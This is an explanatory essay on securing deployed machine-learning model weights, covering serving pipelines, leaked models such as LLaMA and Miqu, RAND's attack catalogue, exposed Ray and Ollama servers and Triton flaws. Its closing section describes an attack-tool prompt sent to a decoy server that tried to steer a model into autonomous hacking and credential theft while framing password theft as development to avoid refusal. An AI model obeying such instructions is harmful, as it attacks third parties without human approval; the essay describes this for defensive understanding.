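# Protecting deployed machine learning models from unauthorised access to the systems that host them

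## How a trained model is stored, loaded and served

A trained machine learning model consists of a very large set of numbers and a much shorter description of how to calculate with them. Companies keep both on computers in data centres that they own or rent, and anyone who can read those computers' storage or memory can copy the model. Protecting a deployed model from unauthorised access therefore means protecting its host, the whole system of disks, servers, specialised chips, network and management software that stores or runs it. Security engineers call this kind of task access control. They decide who may read or change which data, and they build systems that enforce those decisions. How well this works for a model depends a good deal on the model's size and where it is held while in use.

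### Weights and architecture

*SoK*, an early survey of security in machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), describes a model as a function h that takes an input x, such as a sentence or a photograph, and a list of numbers θ, called parameters or weights. The architecture, h, consists of the number of layers, their width, and the operations each layer performs. During training, a learning algorithm runs through many examples and adjusts θ until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. After that, θ usually stays fixed. Computing the function for new inputs is called inference, and this is what a company sells when it sells access to a model.

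Developers usually store a model's architecture and its weights in separate files, according to *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The architecture fits in a short text file, which for Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, records details such as its 24 layers and its width of 2,048 numbers. In the study's tests, vLLM built a model's structure, without the weights, in about a tenth of a second, whatever the model's size. Loading the weights took longer in proportion to their volume, reaching nearly five seconds for a model with 16 billion parameters.

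That volume is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The French company Mistral published the weights of a model that size in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The table below shows the calculation for four models whose developers have published the weights, since the makers of closed models seldom disclose sizes. The figures come from Kabakibo and colleagues, from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, and from two posts by the software developer Simon Willison on models by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025) and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

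| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Storage per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 3.6 GB | 2 bytes |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 375 billion | 758 GB | about 2 bytes |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 959 GB | about 1 byte |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | about 4.5 bits |

Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but takes up only about 1.6 times the space, because it stores each one in fewer bits. Developers can also shrink an existing model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) lists three versions of a model with eight billion parameters, which take up 15.0 GiB at 16 bits per weight, 8.5 GiB at 8 bits and 5.7 GiB at 4 bits (a GiB is about 7 per cent larger than a GB). Halving the bits does not quite halve the size, because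 such versions usually keep some layers at higher precision.

A thief can also round the weights before taking them. The American research organisation RAND therefore advises defenders, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), to assume four bits per weight when they calculate how much data a thief would have to move and how long that would take. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for any one piece of text, but this helps a thief less than rounding does. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23 billion parameters at a time, but its file has to hold all 375 billion.

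### The path of a request

A model's weights are stored as files on disk and loaded before any request arrives. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the loading steps. The serving software (the programs that load a model and answer requests to it) reads the weights array by array into host memory, the server's main memory. It then copies them into the separate memory of the accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which can do huge numbers of multiplications at once. When a model is too big for one accelerator, the software splits the arrays across several.

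If the company encrypts its files, the weights must be decrypted before they reach the accelerator. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches one way to do this. A small loading program obtains the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, and no other program on the server can read the decrypted weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented this as early-stage research, so it shows how a careful company might handle decryption but is not evidence of common practice.

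Yuan and colleagues measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with under ten billion parameters and about 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion, including all the software's preparation. Once ready, a model produced the first piece of an answer in under a second. A commercial service can't make users wait minutes for each reply, so it keeps the weights in memory for as long as it runs.

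The user sends a prompt through the API, the interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs without showing the weights. In Anthropic's account, an API server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and sends them to an inference server. There, the accelerator runs the tokens through the model layer by layer, combining them with the weights at each step. In a language model, the result is a probability for every token that might come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The API server then returns the answer to the user.

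In this design, only the inference server handles the weights, while the user's text passes through both machines. The accelerator normally computes on decrypted weights, which is a weakness when somebody else owns the machine, as is often the case. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its *Security Model* documentation lists four parties in the path of a typical hosted request: the provider of the machines, the operator of the serving platform, the supplier of the model, and the company that puts the service together. In a conventional set-up, the machine provider can read anything in host memory.

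### Where copies accumulate

Most companies have more than one copy of a model to protect. During training, the software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Each saved state, or checkpoint, is a complete model, and one from late in training may be nearly as good as the finished product. *K2-Horizon* lists 68 checkpoints for its largest version alone, which at 758 GB each would fill about 50 terabytes. The K2-Horizon developers publish their checkpoints, but a company that keeps its model secret makes them for the same reason.

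Copies of a model spread after it is trained. RAND names five environments where an organisation has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, the organisation's own internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where a different organisation runs the model. It also finds other copies that are not properly protected, such as backups, research teams' local copies, leftover training checkpoints, and copies that researchers meant to delete. The security team may not know that some of these exist. RAND gives the example of Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment than the main database, where attackers accessed them.

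The public service requires many copies of the weights. A provider with data centres in several regions needs a copy in each, and demand is uneven. Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20 times the average in traffic records from several large operators. Providers respond by starting more instances of the model, each with its own set of weights in memory. Since loading takes time, engineers also look for ways to load the weights early. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes one system that loads models into host memory before anyone requests them and another that puts them on idle GPUs. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving weights in GPU memory after the instance that used them has shut down. These methods save time, but they also mean that the weights may be in the memory of machines that are not serving the model.

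Some copies of a model leave the company that owns it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how the owner can send encrypted model files to another firm, which runs them on its own approved hardware. Smaller models can be stored on phones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the whole model is on the handset. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers and keeping them off local devices. This advice is sound, but the maker of an offline phone app cannot follow it because the app needs the weights on the phone.

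### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties a system should have. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the system's behaviour without permission. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Papernot and colleagues apply these properties to machine learning. They describe an attack on confidentiality as one that exposes the model's structure, its parameters or its training data. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, for example when a car's vision system misreads a traffic sign. An attack on availability makes the model unreliable or inaccessible.

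Stealing weights is a breach of confidentiality that can go unnoticed, because the original stays in place and keeps working. The need for availability makes this theft harder to prevent. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be online almost constantly, which rules out the isolation a company might choose for an archive. Companies may also run several replicas of a model to shorten the wait for users, and each replica is another copy to protect.

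Attackers also differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture, its weights or both, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Someone who steals the weights gains white-box access, and so may someone who buys a phone with a model on it and reverse-engineers the app, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016. The distinction is not sharp, because some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, and even plain answers carry some information about the weights that produced them.

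Besides copying the model, an attacker who holds the weights can search on a private machine for inputs that the model gets wrong, then use those inputs against the original. A loss of confidentiality can therefore lead to a loss of integrity, even if nobody has tampered with the deployed system.

### Why the weights are worth stealing

RAND singles out the weights for protection because making a model is much harder than running one. Producing the weights takes expensive computing power, training data and research into better methods. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are dated, since both companies announced the models in 2023, but RAND's comparison with the cost of inference is still useful. It put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million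 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Reproducing a model without stealing it requires assembling all of those inputs again, whereas someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and hardware to run it.

Hardware is a modest obstacle to running small models and a real but surmountable one for the largest. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* includes runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 66.1 GiB of weights, on a single desktop machine. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 accelerators as compatible with the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Such equipment is expensive, but a company or government could easily afford it.

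The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND also thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The files store the weights as arrays whose dimensions reveal the width of the layers and often their number. A later RAND report, on protecting the techniques and design know-how behind AI, notes that a company can gather its weights in a few places and secure them there, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. The weights are thus the most valuable target for a thief and one of the more practical ingredients of a model to secure.

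The weights lose their value over time, however. Mozilla estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, which limits the value of a theft to someone who only wants a capable model and can wait. Four months may still matter a great deal to a rival company or a state in a close race. RAND also worries about misuse, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer applies to paying users.

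## Why a model is only as confidential as the system that hosts it

The view that keeping a model secret is ordinary security work goes back at least to the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues. Most of the survey concerns attacks that exist only because a system uses machine learning, such as corrupting its training data or finding inputs that fool it. Two sentences cover the confidentiality of a model during training. In them, Papernot and colleagues wrote that confidentiality depends on how much access an attacker can gain to the system holding the model and its data, not on the use of machine learning, and called this "a traditional access control problem".

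The 2016 remark was only about training. A model in training has no outside users, so an attacker who wants its weights has to get into the machines. Outside users can query a deployed model, and its outputs reveal some information about its weights. Papernot and colleagues treated this leakage as a machine learning problem, and described an attack that recovers a model's parameters by solving equations built from its inputs and outputs. Anyone who extends the remark to deployed models has to show that an attacker can't recover the model from its outputs.

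Papernot (2018) wrote in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that a model "can only be as secure as the system that hosts it". The host's security depends on its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for any other protection to hold. Papernot's example of a failure is a side channel in the accelerator, where something like the chip's timing or power use reveals the data that a model is processing. Data can leak this way even if every permission on the server is set correctly. Papernot suggests several layers of defence when engineers can't tell which parts belong to the trusted base.

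This statement describes an upper limit on a model's security. If attackers can read the decrypted weights in the host's memory, nothing about the model will keep those weights secret. Calling confidentiality an access-control problem goes further, because it implies that securing the host is enough. Papernot did not go that far, and in the same talk described attackers who build a substitute for a model from its predictions alone.

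### The argument and its premises

Securing the host is enough only if four things are true:

1. A model consists entirely of data, namely its weights and its architecture.
2. Nobody can make an exact copy without reading that data from a system that holds it.
3. Ordinary security mechanisms determine who can read data on such a system.
4. People who use the model with permission learn nothing that amounts to the model itself.

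Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told American senators that a model is data. According to her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), a thief needs the file of weights, which for today's leading models probably runs to several terabytes.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a case in which a developer withheld something other than the weights. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could get the whole chatbot working with substitute code they found online, but they could not have replaced the weights this way.

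A company also has secrets outside the weights file. Toner mentions an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. The argument does not cover such know-how, which needs separate protection.

The premise about exact copies rests on how training works. A large model's weights are billions of numbers produced by a very long calculation, and nobody can guess them. A rival could train a new model in a similar way, but it would end up with different numbers unless it had the same data, code and random starting values, which the company also keeps on its own machines. The equation-solving attack shows that the premise is false for some simple models. For the leading language models, Toner says that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, cannot steal a model wholesale. But a competitor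 who wants a model that writes software nearly as well doesn't need identical numbers, so ruling out exact copies protects a company less than it might hope.

An operating system treats a file of model weights like any other file, so administrators can restrict who opens it, encrypt it and log each attempt to read it without knowing anything about machine learning. Papernot applies a much older rule of computer security to models. The rule, from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is that a system should check every access to every object. It is harder to follow when another company owns the hardware than when the model runs on a single server that its owner controls. Confidential computing tries to solve this problem.

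The people who build a model often hand it over to others to run. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) argued in *Green Lighting ML* that those who run it often don't know how an attacker might exploit it. They wrote that infrastructure engineers know general security practice but concentrate on keeping the service up and able to grow. They also cited a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. The survey is small and old, and it is weak evidence of whether those companies restricted access to their files. An engineer who has never heard of model extraction can still protect a weights file, provided someone has explained that the file is valuable and that old checkpoints are too.

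The premise about permitted use is the weakest of the four. In its favour, Shevlane points out that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the model's file, but they can also use the model, for example to write an essay, without ever seeing the file. Companies that sell access through an API rely on this separation between using a model and having its file.

The separation is incomplete because every useful answer reveals something about what the model can do. One answer reveals very little, but a patient user can collect millions. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six companies based in China of collecting answers on an industrial scale from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Each individual request can look like one from an ordinary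 customer, so a system that only checks permissions would allow it. The argument is therefore strong for a large model's weights but much weaker for its abilities.

### Four acts under one name

"Unauthorised access" can mean several things, and the argument about hosts applies more to some than to others. Under section 17 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person secures access to a program or data by altering or erasing it, copying or moving it, using it, or having the computer output it. Consent has to be for access "of the kind in question", so permission to run a program is not automatically permission to copy it.

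For a model, it helps to separate four acts:

| Act | What the person gains | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | A copy that runs on any suitable hardware | The model's confidentiality, for good |
| Using the model | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Computing time, and control over who benefits |
| Altering the model | Influence over the answers that others receive | The model's integrity |
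| Running code on the host | Whatever that code has permission to do | Possibly all of the above |

Running code on the host is usually a means to one of the others. A program that an attacker plants on a server may not have permission to read the weights, in which case the model stays confidential unless the attacker finds a way round the restriction. If the program runs with the serving software's permissions, it can read everything that software can. Altering a model doesn't require reading it either, since someone who can overwrite the weights file but not read it could replace the weights with a different set.

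An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how easily people confuse using a model with reading its weights. The company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, to about 40 organisations. Despite the word "leaked" in its title, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of the company's earlier ones. The group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

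The users could query Mythos, but neither account describes anyone reading its weights, although the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that they "leaked" the model. Their access was still serious, given what the model could do, and a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought it almost inevitable once thousands of people at those organisations had access. Because Anthropic still held the only means of running the model, it could end the group's access by closing the route they had used, a remedy that a company loses once outsiders have a copy of its weights.

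### Hard cases

An API is designed to let people query a model without being able to read its weights or anything else on the host. Even if access control achieves this perfectly, the model's answers may still reveal its secrets, and stronger access control doesn't change how much they reveal. Whoever loaded the weights onto the host may also have kept a copy.

Suppose a company encrypts its weights and saves the key in the same folder. An attacker who can read the folder gets both, so the encryption delays that attacker by only a few minutes. It would still help if the company lost a backup that contained the file without the key. Confidentiality depends on whether one person can get both the encrypted file and the key, so the company now has to guard a very small file instead of a very large one. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, however, treats copying data as access, and also outputting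 it in a form that no computer can process. A person who copied the encrypted file could therefore have committed an offence even if they never found the key or learned any of the weights.

A stolen API key is a simpler problem. The key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the paying customer. A thief who has it can use the model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense but, like the customer, cannot read the weights. Authentication has failed because the service mistakes the thief for the customer, and the owner can end the thief's access by cancelling the key. The thief keeps the answers already received. If there are enough of them to train another model, the theft begins to resemble copying the original, though a customer who paid for every answer could do the same.

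An employee who copies what they are allowed to read is a harder case for the argument, and courts have struggled with it too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had used valid credentials to look up a licence plate in return for a promised payment of about $5,000. This broke department rules, and a jury convicted him under the main federal law against hacking. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It read the law as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system, such as a folder. Someone who may enter does not break this law by entering for a bad reason.

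On that reading, an engineer who has permission to open the weights file and opens it to sell a copy would probably not be guilty of hacking, but other laws can apply. Toner notes that in January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential information while working at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. English law also leaves more room for a conviction. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance discusses an employee who had permission to view certain client accounts and deliberately obtained data not covered by that permission. The House of Lords held that this was unauthorised access, but that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority.

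Computers enforce something very like the American test. A file permission determines whether an engineer can open the weights, whatever their reason for doing so. Access control can still reduce the risk from insiders, because a company can let engineers run a model without letting them open its files. This replaces a rule about why engineers may open the files with a technical limit on whether they can. The company can't restrict everyone this way, since someone has to install and maintain the machines. For those people, it depends on arrangements such as requiring a second person's approval.

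Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer confidential, because anyone can download, run and change them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let users take home, while others control users' dealings with it. Changing a copy one has taken home is not an intrusion, but access to the host still matters, because an attacker who altered the official copy could affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The developer therefore still has a reason to control who can write to the official file, but not who can read it.

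### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Two well-known leaks of language models began, or very probably began, with people who had permission to receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Other large companies offered their newest models only through an API or a consumer product, but Meta let outsiders it approved download the weights. CyberScoop reported that the company promised to judge each researcher's application separately, and Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* adds that government officials and members of civil society could also qualify.

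The arrangement lasted only weeks. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package soon after Meta began taking applications. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Someone also submitted a request to add the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Vice said the leak was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had been leaked to the public.

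None of these accounts identifies who first passed the files on or describes a break-in at Meta. Meta had been sending the weights to approved applicants, so the obvious explanation is that one applicant shared the files or failed to protect them.

The French company Mistral has confirmed that one of its models leaked. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users who tested it found that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, on most tests. The Decoder reported that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. According to VentureBeat, some people suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, since the company tended to release models without explanation. On 31 January its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. He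 said Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch also wrote that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantisation made the files smaller and so easier to share and run. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a model as its own. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's worked, but in one version Papernot describes, the developer trains the model to respond in a particular way to a secret input and can then test a suspicious copy by querying it. Papernot thought that thieves have the advantage because the developer has to choose the mark first and marks are often easier to remove than to make robust. A mark that survives can help an owner establish whose model has leaked, but it does not prevent copying, and thousands of people may have the model by then.

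One could read both episodes as failures of access control or as proof that access control is not enough. Meta decided who could read the weights, and as far as anyone has shown, its servers enforced that decision. The problem was that anyone allowed to download the file could also give it to someone else. Once people had downloaded it, the model's confidentiality depended on every recipient's laptop and good behaviour as well as on Meta's servers. For this argument, all of these count as part of the host.

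The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose that each of n recipients has the same chance p of leaking the weights within a year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the risk is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, so these figures are only illustrative. The Mistral case suggests that n should be the number of people who can copy the file. Counting only the organisations that signed an agreement would give far too low a risk.

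A year before LLaMA, Shevlane pointed out that a developer who shares information cannot take it back or be sure that recipients will keep it to themselves, whereas one who offers the model as a service can require users to log in, monitor what they do and withdraw access later. Members of the U.S. Senate (2023) made a similar comparison in a letter to Meta, contrasting its downloads with the centralised access it could have kept. Meta wanted researchers to study and improve the model, and some of that work is difficult or impossible through an API. But once researchers had downloaded LLaMA, Meta could not recover their copies by refusing later applications.

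## How attackers reach the systems that serve models

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights that they had chosen to hand out. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has to worry more about break-ins. Security teams already know most of the ways in from other kinds of company, as we would expect if keeping a model confidential is ordinary security work. But the programs that run models are new, and their developers have repeated some old mistakes.

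### RAND's catalogue of attacks

RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 "attack vectors", each of which could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Number of attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
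| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the program that checks permissions |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out a model's weights from its answers |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Carrying malicious software into an isolated network on a USB stick |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into the building |
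| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Corrupting code that the company builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND classes only five of the 38 attack vectors as specific to AI, and three of those five resemble older attacks. RAND describes attacks on flaws in machine learning software as a subset of running unauthorised code, and tampering with machine learning components as a type of supplier attack. In the third, prompt-triggered code execution, an attacker words a request so that the model runs harmful code. The method is new, but the attacker ends up running code on the host, as in many older attacks. The other two, model extraction and distillation, work through the model's answers and don't require the attacker to enter the host.

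The other 33 attacks would work against any company with valuable data. In one of RAND's examples, attackers used a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer to record the employee's keystrokes, then used the captured password to reach sensitive material at LastPass, the password manager company. In another, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, several times the size of the weights of most of today's leading models, because an access token gave more permission than intended.

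A military takeover and guessing a password each count as one entry in RAND's list, so the number of entries doesn't show how often each attack happens. The list covers only the theft of model weights, so it leaves out attacks such as corrupting training data. A list of every way to harm an AI system would contain a larger share of AI-specific attacks.

To compile the list, RAND interviewed 32 experts and reviewed academic papers, company security reports, government documents and press coverage. Eighteen of the experts worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The rest were six national security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully. Without such evidence, it included an attack if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if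 several of them vouched for non-public cases.

RAND then asked experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. The experts were to assume that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. The scores are rough averages of their opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. For example, RAND (2024) wrote when announcing the study that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

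Each score is the chance that a single operation completes one useful step, not that it steals the model. A thief who needed three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, would complete all of them only about half the time. But popular targets face many operations. If twenty amateurs each had a 10 per cent chance and acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent. Real attackers often try the same flaw, so their chances are not independent, but a weakness that one amateur would probably fail to exploit may still be exploited when many try.

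The experts agreed fairly closely about digital attacks such as password theft, and much less about physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers or spies. Most thought it very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and many of those with a national security background said that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states. RAND's list is therefore a better guide to ordinary hacking than to what a determined government could do. RAND used the scores to help design its five security levels.

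### Servers open to the internet

RAND expected machine learning infrastructure to be more vulnerable than other kinds because the field is young. Developers work fast and rely on a lot of code that nobody has checked for security, and researchers kept finding serious flaws in GPU drivers. Some of the programs were also designed on the assumption that anyone who could reach them had permission to use them, which is tolerable on a private network but dangerous on a public one.

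Ollama is a free program for running language models on your own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. But a user who wants to reach it from a second computer can change one setting and, perhaps without realising it, open the server to everybody. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reported that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 such hosts.

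That figure covers 293 days of scanning, so the number of hosts open on any one day was probably lower. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. The open hosts let outsiders use the owners' computers, but few exposed secret weights, because people mainly use Ollama to run models whose weights are already public. About half of the hosts also let the model run code or contact other systems, which is more serious.

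Companies often use Ray, an open-source program, to divide machine learning work among many machines. A user submits code as a job, and Ray sends it to machines with spare capacity. Ray's interface for submitting jobs does not check who is submitting them. Its developers regard this as a design choice and say that Ray should run on a trusted network, with its users responsible for the security around it.

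In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when their company, Oligo Security, first publicised the problem in March 2024. Some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, while others belonged to start-ups and research laboratories. Criminals had taken over clusters with thousands of machines, possibly since September 2024.

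The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They limited their programs to about 60 per cent of a machine's processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice. They also took database passwords, and on one server they could reach a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers could have stolen proprietary models from some of the machines, but they don't document a case of this. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Even so, intruders who can run any code on a machine that holds unencrypted weights can copy those weights, even if they broke in for another reason.

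Ray's developers have not released a fix for the disputed flaw because they don't think there is anything to correct. A company that updates its software punctually can therefore still have an open cluster. The solution is to put a firewall in front of Ray and require users to log in before they reach it. The developers' position is reasonable for a well-run data centre, but after two years of attacks it looks like a poor default for everyone else.

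### Files that run code and servers with flaws

Loading a model can mean running a program. For years, many developers saved models in pickle, a general-purpose format of the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. Whoever made the file can include other instructions, and the computer will carry those out too. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, which removes this danger from the weights file. But model repositories often also contain scripts, so users who run them still have to trust their authors.

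In May 2026 attackers exploited this trust with a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's branding, cited invented research papers and used fake likes and downloads to push the repository to the top of the site's trending list. The repository delivered an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable data from the computer it runs on. CipherWatch puts the number of victims at 244,000, but any such estimate is doubtful because the attackers inflated the download count. An engineer who ran the program on a work computer could have given the attackers a way into the employer's systems, even if the employer stored its own models safely.

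The serving software can also have flaws. Triton is a widely used NVIDIA program that runs models and answers requests to them. In August 2025 the security company Wiz published *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, which describes how an outsider with no password could potentially take complete control of a Triton server. One of Triton's error messages revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton also let users exchange data with it through shared memory, but it did not check that the area a user named was their own. Together these faults let an outsider read and alter Triton's private memory.

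Neither fault has much to do with machine learning. The shared memory feature broke the old rule that a system should check every access to every object. It existed to avoid the delay of sending large amounts of data over a network, and operators have a strong motive to save time because accelerators are expensive and users dislike waiting. Wiz says an attacker could steal the model, intercept users' data or change the model's answers, but it was not describing an actual theft.

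Wiz reported the faults to NVIDIA on 15 May, and NVIDIA released a corrected version on 4 August, the day Wiz published them. Once a fault is public, companies may have little time to install the correction before attackers exploit the fault. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attacks on a critical flaw in LiteLLM within five days of the flaw's disclosure. Programs like LiteLLM, which pass requests on to many companies' models, are attractive targets because they usually hold the API keys for all of those services.

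Cloud customers often share physical machines. The cloud company commonly separates their programs with containers, which give each program its own view of the files and network while all of them use the same underlying operating system. A program that escapes its container may be able to reach another customer's data. Wiz had previously found two such escapes in NVIDIA software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*, the Triton findings came two weeks after news of a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use a GPU.

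Data can also leak through the accelerator. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw, LeftoverLocals, that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory. Operating systems have long prevented this in main memory, but some GPUs did not yet offer the same protection. RAND notes that the leaked data might include model weights or a model's answers to other people. Here too, researchers found the problem, and it did not come to light through a known theft.

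Companies can prevent or limit most of these problems with measures that predate language models. A later RAND list has 19 controls for protecting the weights of deployed models, and most are things a careful bank already does, such as encryption, separate networks, locked rooms and regular updates. Only one, differential privacy, changes how a model is trained. It limits what the trained model can reveal about individual items in its training data.

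### Using a model without stealing it

Many attackers want to use a model at somebody else's expense rather than steal its weights. Security researchers call this unauthorised use LLMjacking, and it requires only an open server or a stolen API key.

In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were attempts to list the server's models, use stolen API keys or find configuration files. The total therefore reflects how many people and programs were looking for open models, and is weak evidence of how many would have used one.

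One visitor sent the decoy the complete instructions for an automated attack tool. The tool's operators expected a real model to read them and direct the attack. The model was supposed to look for other vulnerable computers, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The instructions described about 74 tools for the model to use. The operators also tried to stop the model from refusing, partly by presenting password theft as ordinary software development.

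This arrangement gave the operators more than free computing. They had no account that a commercial provider could close after noticing the misuse, and anyone who traced the model's part in the attack would have reached the server's owner first. The owner pays for the electricity or for each token and may also have to explain why the server was used in attacks on other people. In most cases, though, cutting off access ends the theft, as it does with any stolen API key.

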